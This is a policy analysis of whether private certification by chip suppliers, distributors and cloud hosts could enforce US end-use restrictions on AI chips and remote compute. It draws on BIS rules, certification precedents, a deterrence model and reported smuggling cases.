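# Market-based certification of AI chips and cloud compute: can traders enforce end-use restrictions without a treaty body?

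## How AI chips are sold and rented, and what is restricted

AI chips are processors for training or running large AI models. Manufacturers sell them singly or inside servers, and companies can also rent computing power from chips in someone else's data centre. This is known as cloud compute, though regulators tend to call it remote access. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may obtain the most powerful AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. It argues that the computing power behind commercial AI can also serve weapons design, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency responsible for exports with both civilian and military uses, administers the restrictions.

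Market-based certification is one proposal for enforcing end-use restrictions. Firms that make, ship, finance or host chips would deal only with parties whose compliance an assessor has confirmed, so uncertified parties would find it hard to buy, sell or rent chips. How well this could work depends on who the traders are and what the rules forbid them to do.

### From designer to cloud customer

NVIDIA and AMD design AI chips but do not manufacture them. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that prints circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC of Taiwan is the foundry for NVIDIA's data-centre chips. A packager then joins the silicon to its memory and tests the result. Very few companies can do this work for the most advanced chips, and BIS already uses the foundries as a checkpoint. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that foundries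 must send BIS quarterly reports on certain chip designers among their customers. The reports cover the foundries' know-your-customer (KYC) checks of a customer's identity, ownership and purpose.

After packaging, AI chips reach final customers by different routes. Some customers buy directly from the chip designer. Others buy from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which build the chips into complete machines. Others buy through distributors, which are wholesalers. Only a few distributors are large (Avellar and Grunewald name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), and they rarely sell directly to final customers. They supply a great many resellers, which are mostly small and spread across the world.

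The chip designer often has no direct dealings with the company that will run its chips. NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, part of its annual filing, lists distributors, server manufacturers, cloud providers, AI model makers and system integrators among its direct customers. Even for large, legitimate sales, NVIDIA, the largest seller in the market, estimates where its products went. In the same filing, it estimates that 76% of its fiscal year 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan ultimately came from customers in the United States and Europe.

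After a server reaches a data centre, its owner may use it, rent it to a cloud provider, or act as a cloud provider itself, and a cloud customer may pass access on to somebody else. Freight forwarders, warehouses, insurers, lenders and banks never run the chips, but few chips would move without them. For certification, every firm between the designer and the final user counts as an intermediary, since each can decline a deal.

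The trade therefore has few firms at the top and many lower down. This makes a standard easier to impose, because a handful of designers, foundries and server makers could pass it on to everyone who buys from them. But it also makes it harder to catch diversion, which is the movement of a chip, or of access to it, to a place, user or use that the rules forbid. Smuggling typically starts with a lawful shipment to an approved buyer, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In one reported case the paper describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China.

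### Location, user and use

A restriction can govern where a chip ends up (its end location), who controls or rents it (its end user), or what that user does with it (its end use). A chip can be in a permitted country and belong to a permitted owner, yet still train a model for a company that could not lawfully have bought it.

US rules contain all three kinds, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, has an example of each:

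- **End location.** Anyone sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there.
- **End user.** Sales to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo need a licence wherever in the world the chips are going. China is under such an embargo. For short, these are restricted-country companies.
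- **End use.** A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives restricted-country companies access to a large amount of computing power.

These categories overlap in practice. BIS waives the five-country requirement for companies with US headquarters, provided the seller reports the sale, so a rule about places depends partly on who is buying. The data-centre rule is formally about use, but whether it applies depends mostly on the renter's nationality. Only its exemption for commercial recommender systems, which pick the products or posts that shops and social media show their users, depends on what the chips are computing.

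"A large amount" is defined using a measure called total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. If the chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. Multiplying by length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter, cruder numbers. NVIDIA's H100, an older chip that researchers still use as a common unit, performs just under 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. BIS set the threshold for its data-centre rule at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates with about 750 H100s.

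The three kinds of restriction also call for different evidence. An inspector in the right building can confirm a chip's location if told which chips should be there. Establishing the end user means searching company registers, which can be very slow if the owners want to stay hidden. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that works from trade and corporate records, examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported US$4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware between 2022 and 2025. Although the company was already under US scrutiny, C4ADS could say only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. End use is even harder for an outsider to establish, because a server looks the same from the outside whether it is ranking shop listings or training a frontier model.

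Renting makes the distinction matter in practice. In the mid-2020s a company headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best AI chips, but it appeared free to rent time on them in a third country, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. BIS had advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because the supplier ships nothing to the user; WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's commentary, quotes the guidance. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. A control based only on location and ownership would have given regulators little reason to object to a data centre there that a local company owned and a Chinese company rented.

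### Licences and the reach of US law

An export licence is a government's permission to send a given item to a given recipient. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, an overview by the US law firm Morrison Foerster, lists four factors that determine whether a sale needs one: how the rules classify the item, the destination country, the end user and the end use. Companies that sell without a required licence risk fines and years of compulsory audits and reporting, and individuals can go to prison. A licence can also carry conditions that bind the buyer after delivery. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider some sales of earlier-generation chips to China case by case. One of its conditions was that the buyer screen its remote users to keep out barred parties (Federal Register, 2026).

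The US can also require a licence for re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and for in-country transfers, which are changes in who holds the goods or how they are used within one foreign country. Nover's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* describes a reported 2024 sale by a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai of more than 1,000 Dell servers containing H100s to Russian companies. Although the seller was not American, the servers were still subject to US export controls when they left India.

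US officials sum up this claim in the phrase "the law follows the goods". It also covers goods that were never in the United States. CNAS explains that the licensing requirements reach any sufficiently powerful AI chip that contains American components or was made with American tools or software, even if the factory is in Taiwan and the buyer in Brazil. BIS kept this worldwide reach when it rewrote its rules in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. BIS also made clear that a later change of use can require a licence even if whoever holds the chips by then had no part in the original sale.

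The US can assert jurisdiction abroad more easily than it can exercise it. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company on its own, but a criminal case needs an indictment from the US Department of Justice and, for a defendant abroad, usually extradition, which the other government must grant. BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, a public list of parties that exporters may not sell controlled goods to without a licence. CNAS objects to relying on the list because listing is slow. Registering a shell company takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while uncovering what it does and listing it can take years.

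### Who answers for a resold chip

Much of a seller's liability depends on what it knew. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS publishes lists of red flags, signs that a buyer may not be what it claims, and a seller who sees one must inquire before going ahead. A seller also may not deliberately avoid learning the truth, which BIS calls self-blinding. BIS gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the goods for.

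The US prosecution of ALX Solutions, a Californian company, illustrates the red flags that can accompany chip smuggling. According to the complaint, which Morrison Foerster summarises, the company was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips in question. It declared the chips as low-technology goods, named freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia as the final recipients, and sold to firms with no history of using such hardware and no infrastructure to run it. It also received about US$1 million from a company in China that was not listed as a recipient. Most of these alleged signs could have been noticed without a secret source. But a bank saw the payments while a forwarder handled the boxes, so perhaps no single firm saw enough of the pattern to be sure.

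Suppose a server maker sells to a distributor, the distributor to a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller to a new company in Malaysia, which ships the machines to Shenzhen without a licence. The Malaysian company has broken US law. The Singapore reseller has too if it knew about the plan or ignored red flags. According to Avellar and Grunewald, server makers and chip designers such as NVIDIA are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they know that the reseller means to divert them. Each additional resale makes them less likely to know.

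BIS has tried to extend the duty to ask questions further down the supply chain. Under its November 2026 rule, a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about later changes of use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a data centre's failure to give enough information about its customers is a red flag, which the supplier must resolve before shipping. This makes honest ignorance less likely when a supplier sells directly to a data centre, but it does much less to stop a reseller who lies plausibly. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds that enforcement gaps remain even though BIS requires exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, and recommends stronger and more consistent verification by intermediaries.

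The gap has more to do with which firms US authorities can reach than with a missing prohibition. The firms they can most easily punish sit near the top of the supply chain and can often say truthfully that they did not know of any violation. The firms that do know are lower down, frequently abroad, and cheap to set up and abandon. Tracing a chip through them would require access to foreign company records and perhaps inspections abroad, which Avellar and Grunewald consider impractical without formal cooperation between governments. Allegations collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation, add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025.

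For nuclear material, states have partly dealt with this problem by treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors and runs cameras inside countries' nuclear facilities with their consent. No such agency exists for AI chips, and the US government is less able to enforce its restrictions each time a chip is resold. That leaves open the question of who else could enforce them.

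## What market-based certification is, and the argument for it

Certification would give the companies that buy, sell and host AI chips part of the job of enforcing end-use restrictions. It is an ordinary commercial practice outside AI. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from a former international association of accreditation bodies, defines it as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". This means that an outsider formally states that someone or something meets certain requirements. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, which reproduces the same international vocabulary, notes that such a statement is not itself a legal guarantee. Its effect depends on how other people respond when they see it or when it is missing.

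A market-based scheme has four parts. A standard lists what a party must do, and an assessor checks whether the party does it. A certificate records the result, and others can look it up and the assessor can withdraw it. Traders refuse to deal with anyone who lacks the certificate.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber, has a version of all four. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe how it works. More than forty certification bodies audit forestry companies against the FSC's standards, and a separate organisation accredits the auditors. Certified wood then passes only between certified firms, because nobody can tell a responsibly grown plank from any other by looking at it. (An hour of computing time has the same problem. A chip at least has a serial number.)

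The FSC's sanction is fairly mild, though. Certified wood can fetch a higher price, so a sawmill that loses its certificate may lose that premium, but it can still sell to customers who do not care about certification. Smugglers are not after a premium, so a scheme for AI chips would have to make chips unobtainable for uncertified buyers, or at least slow and expensive to get.

A new data centre in Malaysia that wants 2,000 AI servers would first hire an auditor to check its owners, building and customer list against the standard. The server maker, the freight forwarder and the bank would each look for the data centre on a public register before dealing with it. If the auditor came back a year later and found half the servers missing, it would withdraw the certificate. The data centre would then lose its next order, its supply of spare parts and perhaps its loan, and no ministry or court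 would have taken part at any stage.

### How it differs from a licence, a declaration or an inspection

An export licence can set the same conditions as a certificate. Besides screening remote users, licensees selling chips to China must identify downstream users and restrict resale, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). But a government agency grants a licence and breaking its terms is an offence, whereas a certificate comes from an assessor, who may be private, and a holder that loses it also loses its trading partners.

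A declaration is a buyer's written statement of who will use the chips and for what, and nobody else checks it. In arguing for outside monitoring, Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared the agency's inspections to those of a lift company. He said a notice that the building's owner had inspected the lift might be less credible than one from the lift company.

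A company's internal compliance programme takes more work than a declaration but has the same weakness. In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced a programme to verify where its American chips are, track their use cryptographically and keep a continuous record of who controls them. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026) reports that a senior US State Department official called this a pilot for a possible voluntary model. The programme may well produce better evidence than many outside audits. But G42 runs it, and the announcement mentions channels to regulators but no independent assessor who could fail the company. The programme would become part of a certification scheme if such an assessor checked the records and traders acted on the result.

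Treaty inspection is closer to certification because the inspectors are outsiders, but their right to enter a building and any punishment that follows both come from an agreement between governments. Some proposals for AI would work this way. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), domestic authorities hold complete records of chip sales and international inspectors spot-check samples. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have a multilateral council write the rules for chip exports and national agencies enforce them by granting or denying licences.

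### How much of the work a state does

Certification schemes vary a great deal in how far they rely on governments. In order of increasing state participation:

1. Private parties do everything. The FSC is an example, since buyers choose whether to insist on certified wood.
2. Private parties certify, and a law makes companies disclose what they buy. A US law of 2010 requires listed companies to report whether certain minerals in their products come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, and private programmes audit the smelters.
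3. A law requires an audit, and private firms carry it out. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, proposes this for AI chips, with auditors who hold BIS accreditation.
4. A government certifies firms itself. BIS does this with validated end users, buyers it vets in advance. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from a Georgetown University think tank, describes a voluntary version for data-centre operators that the Biden administration launched.
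5. Governments certify one another. The legal scholar van Aaken (2008), in *Effectuating Public International Law Through Market Mechanisms?*, gives the example of the Kimberley Process, whose members trade rough diamonds only among themselves, to keep out stones that finance civil wars.

Traders in all these schemes apply broadly the same sanction, refusing to trade in uncertified goods, but they have different reasons for doing so. A furniture maker turns down uncertified wood because it or its customers care about certification. A diamond importer in a country in the Kimberley Process turns down an uncertified stone because the law forbids the import. The more a scheme relies on such laws, the less it depends on traders' goodwill and the less accurate it is to call it market-based.

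### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed a scheme near the state end of this scale. Governments would set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions rather than firms. To be certified, a country would have to write minimum international standards for civilian AI into its own law and show that it could enforce them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

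Countries would apply the standards to the chip trade through domestic licensing. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, each country would license frontier models above a threshold of, for example, 10²⁴ training operations, the firms that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre would have to account for every chip it bought, report customers who were training frontier models, and refuse computing power to unlicensed AI firms. Cloud providers would therefore turn customers away much as they would in a private scheme, but under state licensing rules.

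Sanctions between states usually suffer from free-riding, because each country would rather others bore the cost of punishing a violator. The proposal would therefore make the trade bans a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with uncertified jurisdictions would lose its own certificate, so punishment would be the default and countries would have to organise to prevent it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this stricter agreement would take more political will to launch and could unravel if a few key markets left.

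Trager and colleagues borrow the idea from aviation, shipping and banking. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees air safety but does not ban anyone from flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar airlines from countries that fall short, which gives those countries a strong reason to improve. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, relies on banks in a similar way. Van Aaken recounts that the task force blacklisted 23 jurisdictions in 2000 and 2001 and told financial institutions to give their transactions special attention, which made doing business with them considerably more expensive. By the end of 2006 none was left on the list, although the task force's recommendations are not legally binding. This shows that market pressure can change what governments put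 into law, but Trager and colleagues concede that it is harder to say whether it reduced money laundering.

The pressure in these cases is commercial, but governments decide where to apply it. The International AI Organization would likewise need states to agree on standards and build its certificates into import and export law, and it would be a new international organisation. It might not need a treaty, though. Trager and colleagues point out that neither the body that manages the internet's domain names nor the International Organization for Standardization was created by treaty, and they consider a non-profit or a public-private partnership as alternatives. In a shorter companion piece, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major countries could start the organisation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI,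 an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes a treaty, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips.

Certifying countries is a blunt way to deal with chip smuggling. A country can have sound laws and competent regulators and still contain a reseller who ships servers to a shell company. Withdrawing the country's certificate would be disproportionate, but leaving it in place would do nothing about the reseller. Certifying firms would be more precise, if it could work without involving so many governments.

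### Five premises

The case for leaving enforcement to traders rests on five premises:

1. The traders who refuse uncertified parties control enough of the supply for exclusion to hurt.
2. Assessors can tell compliance from violation.
3. Assessors report what they find.
4. Traders act when a party loses its certificate.
5. None of this needs a state.

The first four resemble the conditions under which van Aaken thinks exclusion from a market can enforce international rules. The scheme must cover most of the market, its members must be able to exclude others, and violations must become known. It also helps if the scheme expels members who fail to report. She did not expect this to work in every field. The exception she named was security, which is the main reason for restricting AI chips.

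These four conditions depend on each other. A firm that is tempted to divert chips can weigh its gain, G, against its loss from exclusion, L. But exclusion follows only if the assessor detects the diversion (with probability d), then reports it (r), and traders then act (a). So the threat deters the firm if

d × r × a × L > G

If each probability were 80%, their product would be about 51%, and the loss would have to be roughly twice the gain. If any of them were close to zero, the other two would hardly matter.

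The premise about "enough of the supply" is true if a buyer who is refused cannot get what it wants elsewhere, so no fixed market share counts as enough. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts TSMC's 2025 share of advanced packaging at roughly 90%, and only three companies make the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. A chip designer refused by these suppliers would have almost no alternative. The three largest cloud infrastructure providers hold 63% of their market, so a customer they refuse can still try the providers that hold the rest. TSMC's refusal would affect data centres only if every firm in between also enforced it. A smuggler who wants a couple of thousand chips needs only one seller willing to ignore the restrictions.

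Whether assessors can tell compliance from violation depends on what the rule restricts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that US export controls depend on an ability to check end users and end uses after the sale, but do not provide it. Certification would depend on the same ability. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten verification methods that could be ready within about a year. The only methods they rate "high" for effectiveness are for checking location; the best rating for checking end users and end uses is "medium".

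Location checks can fail even when the inspector is in the right building. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, who allegedly set out dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines that had gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Assessors don't have to catch every such trick for the premise to hold, but they must catch enough to worry smugglers without failing many honest firms by mistake. Otherwise, honest firms will see no point in paying for a certificate.

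An assessor who finds a violation then has to report it, even though doing so may lose them a client, since the company under inspection often pays for the assessment. For this premise to be true, assessors must expect to lose more by keeping quiet. Accreditation is the usual way to create that incentive, because an auditor who loses it loses all its clients at once. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has no system for accrediting auditors. The report must also reach the traders, so a confidential letter to the data centre's management is not enough.

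Traders have to notice that a buyer has lost its certificate and then refuse a profitable sale. Each would rather let others refuse, because the last willing seller can charge an excluded buyer more. Van Aaken thinks this problem is smaller where traders learn about violators through ordinary deals, because checking then takes little effort. She also cites experiments in which people punish cheats at their own expense. But she concludes from the diamond trade that such schemes need end consumers who might boycott the product. People choose their own engagement rings, but hardly anyone knows which data centre runs the chatbot they use. Chip traders would therefore need some other reason to refuse, such as the fear of losing their own certificates or of a fine, which only a state could impose.

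The remaining claim is that no state is needed. Every market depends on courts to uphold contracts and property, so a fairer reading is that no government has to do anything specifically for the scheme, such as write its standard, make anyone join, accredit its assessors or punish those who lie. Even this is hard to test for AI chips, because the restrictions in question are already US law. A private scheme could adopt them as its standard, but its members would then refuse some customers partly because BIS might otherwise punish them. The claim therefore depends on how many members would keep refusing those customers if BIS stopped enforcing its rules. Van Aaken gives little reason to expect that many would. In the regimes she studied where no court could enforce the rules, she thinks neither states nor private parties could have secured compliance alone, though together they might.

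### If only the last premise fails

If the first four premises are true only with some governments' help, traders cannot enforce the restrictions by themselves, but that does not mean a treaty body is needed. A single government can use its own law to require audits, prosecute auditors who lie and fine traders who ignore a lost certificate. This may be the only way to make assessors report and traders act reliably. Governments can do less to improve detection. They can sometimes compel a company to give access to its premises or records, but a government inspector can mistake a dummy server for a real one just as a private auditor can.

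It is less clear how many governments would have to take part. Van Aaken argues that the United States could not have imposed the money-laundering standards alone and needed all the large financial centres on its side, because the others would have profited from its stricter rules. The United States is in a stronger position with AI chips because its licensing rules reach worldwide, but it still needs other governments' consent to inspect abroad. The weaker conclusion, that certification needs some states but no treaty body, therefore assumes that the countries where companies make and host the chips will cooperate without an international organisation to hold them to it.

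A failure of one of the other premises could be more serious, because a treaty might not fix it. If private assessors cannot tell what a customer is computing on a rented chip, treaty inspectors with the same access and methods will not be able to either.

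## Whether refusing to trade is a strong enough sanction

The threat of exclusion deters a trader only if the expected loss exceeds the gain from the forbidden sale, G. Governments can add a legal penalty to the loss of trade, so the condition becomes

p × (V + F) > G

where V is the profit the trader expects from future certified trade, F is the penalty, and p combines the chances of detection, reporting and action. (Using a single p is a simplification. Trading partners can drop a firm on suspicion, while a court needs proof.)

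### A distributor and a shell company

In an invented example, a distributor sells US$2 billion of AI servers a year at a profit of 3%, or US$60 million. If losing its certificate would shut it out of the trade for five years, V is about US$300 million. A smuggler offers it US$15 million for servers that cost US$10 million. That markup is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts resale prices for smuggled chips at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Leaving fines aside, the distributor would risk US$300 million to gain US$5 million, so it should refuse if it sees more than a 1.7% chance of exclusion.

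Now suppose somebody registers a shell company for US$10,000, buys the same servers, sells them at the same markup and lets the company lapse. The shell has no future trade to lose, so it can lose at most the US$10,000 setup cost. Even certain detection would not deter its owner, who would gain US$5 million.

| Trader and sale | Gain | Future trade at risk | Chance of exclusion needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
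| Distributor smuggles US$10 million of servers | US$5 million | US$300 million | 1.7% |
| Distributor smuggles US$200 million of servers | US$100 million | US$300 million | 33% |
| Shell smuggles US$10 million of servers | US$5 million | none | no chance is high enough |
| Distributor sells US$10 million of servers to the shell at the normal price | US$0.3 million | US$300 million | 0.1% |

Very large orders weaken the sanction even for the distributor, because the profit from smuggling grows with the size of the order while the value of its future trade stays the same. The condition also treats a company as a single decision-maker, but a sales manager can collect a commission or a bribe while the employer bears most of the loss. Super Micro had a great deal of lawful trade to lose when, according to US prosecutors, its co-founder helped to divert servers. He has pleaded not guilty.

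Real smugglers may fall between the distributor and the shell. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the indictment of Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he gave manufacturers false papers naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight forwarders send the servers on to China. One purchase order, for 27 servers with H100 chips, totaled about US$7.6 million. In 2024 his company allegedly received more than US$176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies as part of the scheme. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the threat of losing its lawful business would have deterred the company only if that business was very profitable.

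The sanction therefore has to fall on whoever supplies the shell company. A distributor that sells to a shell at the normal price earns only its normal margin, because the smuggler keeps the markup. A careless sale would risk years of trade for that margin, so a small chance of exclusion should be enough to make the distributor check its customers, provided the scheme punishes it for failing to check.

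That condition is hard to write well. If suppliers lost their certificates whenever a customer's customer diverted a chip, they would stop selling to small or new firms in Southeast Asia, most of which may be honest. Revoking certificates only when suppliers knew about the diversion would give them a reason not to find out. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that chips reach China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. A workable standard would probably hold each firm responsible for its checks on its direct customers, including whether those customers check their own. The duty would then apply to the shell's supplier without making NVIDIA responsible for every resale.

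### What legal penalties add

Unlike the loss from being refused trade, fines grow with the size of the sale. The maximum US civil penalty for an export violation is twice the value of the transaction or a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. If the distributor in the example also faced the maximum fine on its US$200 million sale, the chance of punishment needed to deter it would fall from 33% to about 14%.

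The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has imposed the maximum penalty on a large company. BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) announced a settlement with Applied Materials, a Californian manufacturer that had shipped about US$126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through South Korea without a licence. The US$252 million penalty was the second highest that BIS had ever imposed. The company also agreed to several audits of its compliance programme.

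Such a fine seems less of a deterrent when compared with the markup. If a trader has no certified business to lose but enough money to pay, a fine of twice the purchase price deters it only if the chance of punishment is more than half the markup, measured as a share of the purchase price. At the resale prices Epoch AI gives, that threshold is 25% to 50%. BIS usually settles for less than the maximum, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*, and a shell company would not pay at all.

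The threat of prison can deter the person behind a shell company even if the company has nothing to lose. Lui could face more than 20 years in prison if convicted on all charges, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. But he was in California, where federal agents could arrest him, and a partner who stays abroad runs a smaller risk. By November 2026, US authorities had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

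Fines can also be small relative to the profits of firms at the top of the supply chain. NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) gives NVIDIA's profit for its latest quarter as US$65.3 billion. At that rate, the company earns the amount of Applied Materials' penalty in under nine hours. It would earn US$5 billion, the maximum fine for a diversion worth US$2.5 billion, in about a week. (No one has accused NVIDIA of abetting smuggling.) Losing the right to export could hurt a company of this size much more than a fine.

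Governments can also cut a company off from trade. The Applied Materials settlement included a suspended denial order, according to Mondaq. A denial order bars a company from dealing in goods covered by US export rules, and a suspended one takes effect only if the company breaks its settlement. A denial order does what market-based certification is supposed to do, except that other traders must comply by law.

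Private refusal can take effect faster than legal penalties, and prompt punishment deters more than delayed punishment. Applied Materials made its illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022 and settled in 2026, while a supplier can stop the next shipment the same day it suspects a violation. But a supplier acting on suspicion can also ruin an honest buyer, so a private scheme would need some form of appeal.

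### Certification as a club

The distributor's V depends on what its certificate is worth. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, writing mainly about environmental standards, treat voluntary certification schemes as clubs. Each provides what economists call a club good, which members can share without using it up and the club can keep from non-members. For a firm with a green certificate, the good is reputation. Customers and regulators cannot see how cleanly each factory runs, so they trust the label, and all members benefit from that trust.

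A club of this kind must offer enough to make firms join despite the burdens of membership, and it must stop members from taking the label while neglecting the standard. A strict standard makes the label more valuable but deters some firms from joining. Without enforcement, the worst members can benefit from the reputation of the best until outsiders notice and the label is worth little to anyone. Potoski and Prakash therefore stress outside audits, public disclosure and penalties. They found that American facilities that adopted ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires outside audits, complied better with air-pollution law.

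A club for AI chips would offer its members access to the chips. This is a much stronger reason to join than reputation, since a data centre can operate without a green label but not without processors. Unlike a good reputation, which many members can have at once, a chip sold to one member is unavailable to the others. While chips are scarce, a supplier loses almost no revenue by refusing an uncertified buyer, because it can sell to a certified one instead. If supply caught up with demand, every refusal would mean a lost sale, and members would find the rules more of a burden.

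Excluding people from the club also raises chip prices outside it, because buyers who cannot get chips lawfully bid against each other for the few that leak out. Higher prices increase G for any member willing to sell, so a club that excludes buyers effectively has to monitor its members more closely than one that does so poorly.

Events in 2025 are consistent with this. In April the US began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. The Financial Times, cited by Epoch AI, reported that smugglers moved more than US$1 billion of AI chips into China between then and July, and one vendor reportedly handled US$400 million. When the US lifted the restriction, grey-market demand seemed to fall at first. One episode cannot prove the theory, and other things changed that year, including the arrival of newer chips that Chinese buyers wanted more.

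### Who could refuse, and who did

Chip design is concentrated enough that exclusion would hurt. The Los Angeles Times describes NVIDIA's processors as still dominant in AI data centres, and in 2025 they supplied perhaps twenty times as much computing power as Huawei's. Fabrication is at least as concentrated, because NVIDIA depends on TSMC, which also dominates advanced packaging. If NVIDIA and TSMC refused to supply a country or a large cloud provider, it could not replace them at a similar scale.

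Server sales are more spread out. Besides Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, Epoch AI mentions Asus, whose machines reporters found on China's black market, and Aivres, which reportedly supplied Megaspeed. A buyer turned away by one of these seven can try the other six, and then many distributors and resellers. NVIDIA could close most of these routes by making its direct customers apply the same checks to their own customers. But nobody in the market can make NVIDIA apply those checks by refusing to trade with it, because TSMC would have to give up one of its most important customers and data centres would have to give up the chips they run on.

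The clearest test of whether suppliers act on a warning is Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose ownership C4ADS could not determine. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Huang told senators that NVIDIA's general counsel had done so because some inspections of shipments had been blocked. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Huang said NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling. By late 2026, prosecutors were investigating the company but had not charged it.

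NVIDIA gave up a customer that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its hardware, well over a year before the criminal investigation became public. This is some evidence that traders act, but weaker evidence that they act without a state, because NVIDIA acted only after federal investigators had asked for its records. A company's own list also binds only that company, and becomes a market-wide sanction only if other sellers copy it.

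Suppliers may also disagree with governments about what counts as a warning. In the Super Micro case, US officials said NVIDIA should have noticed that the buyer, a start-up in Bangkok, did not have enough data-centre space for the servers it ordered. NVIDIA's spokesperson called such a company's growth plan "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Start-ups do often order equipment before they have somewhere to put it, but the supplier deciding whether an order is suspicious also profits from the sale.

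NVIDIA has since begun to attach conditions to its sales that resemble a club's rules. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US must provide more information on where their chips are, using a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalty for failing to comply. The announcement is hard to attribute to market pressure, because it came the day before Huang was due to answer questions in Congress.

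### How many chips leak

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (90% confidence interval), with a median of 660,000. The estimate combines two approaches that should in principle give the same answer, because every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and find a buyer in China.

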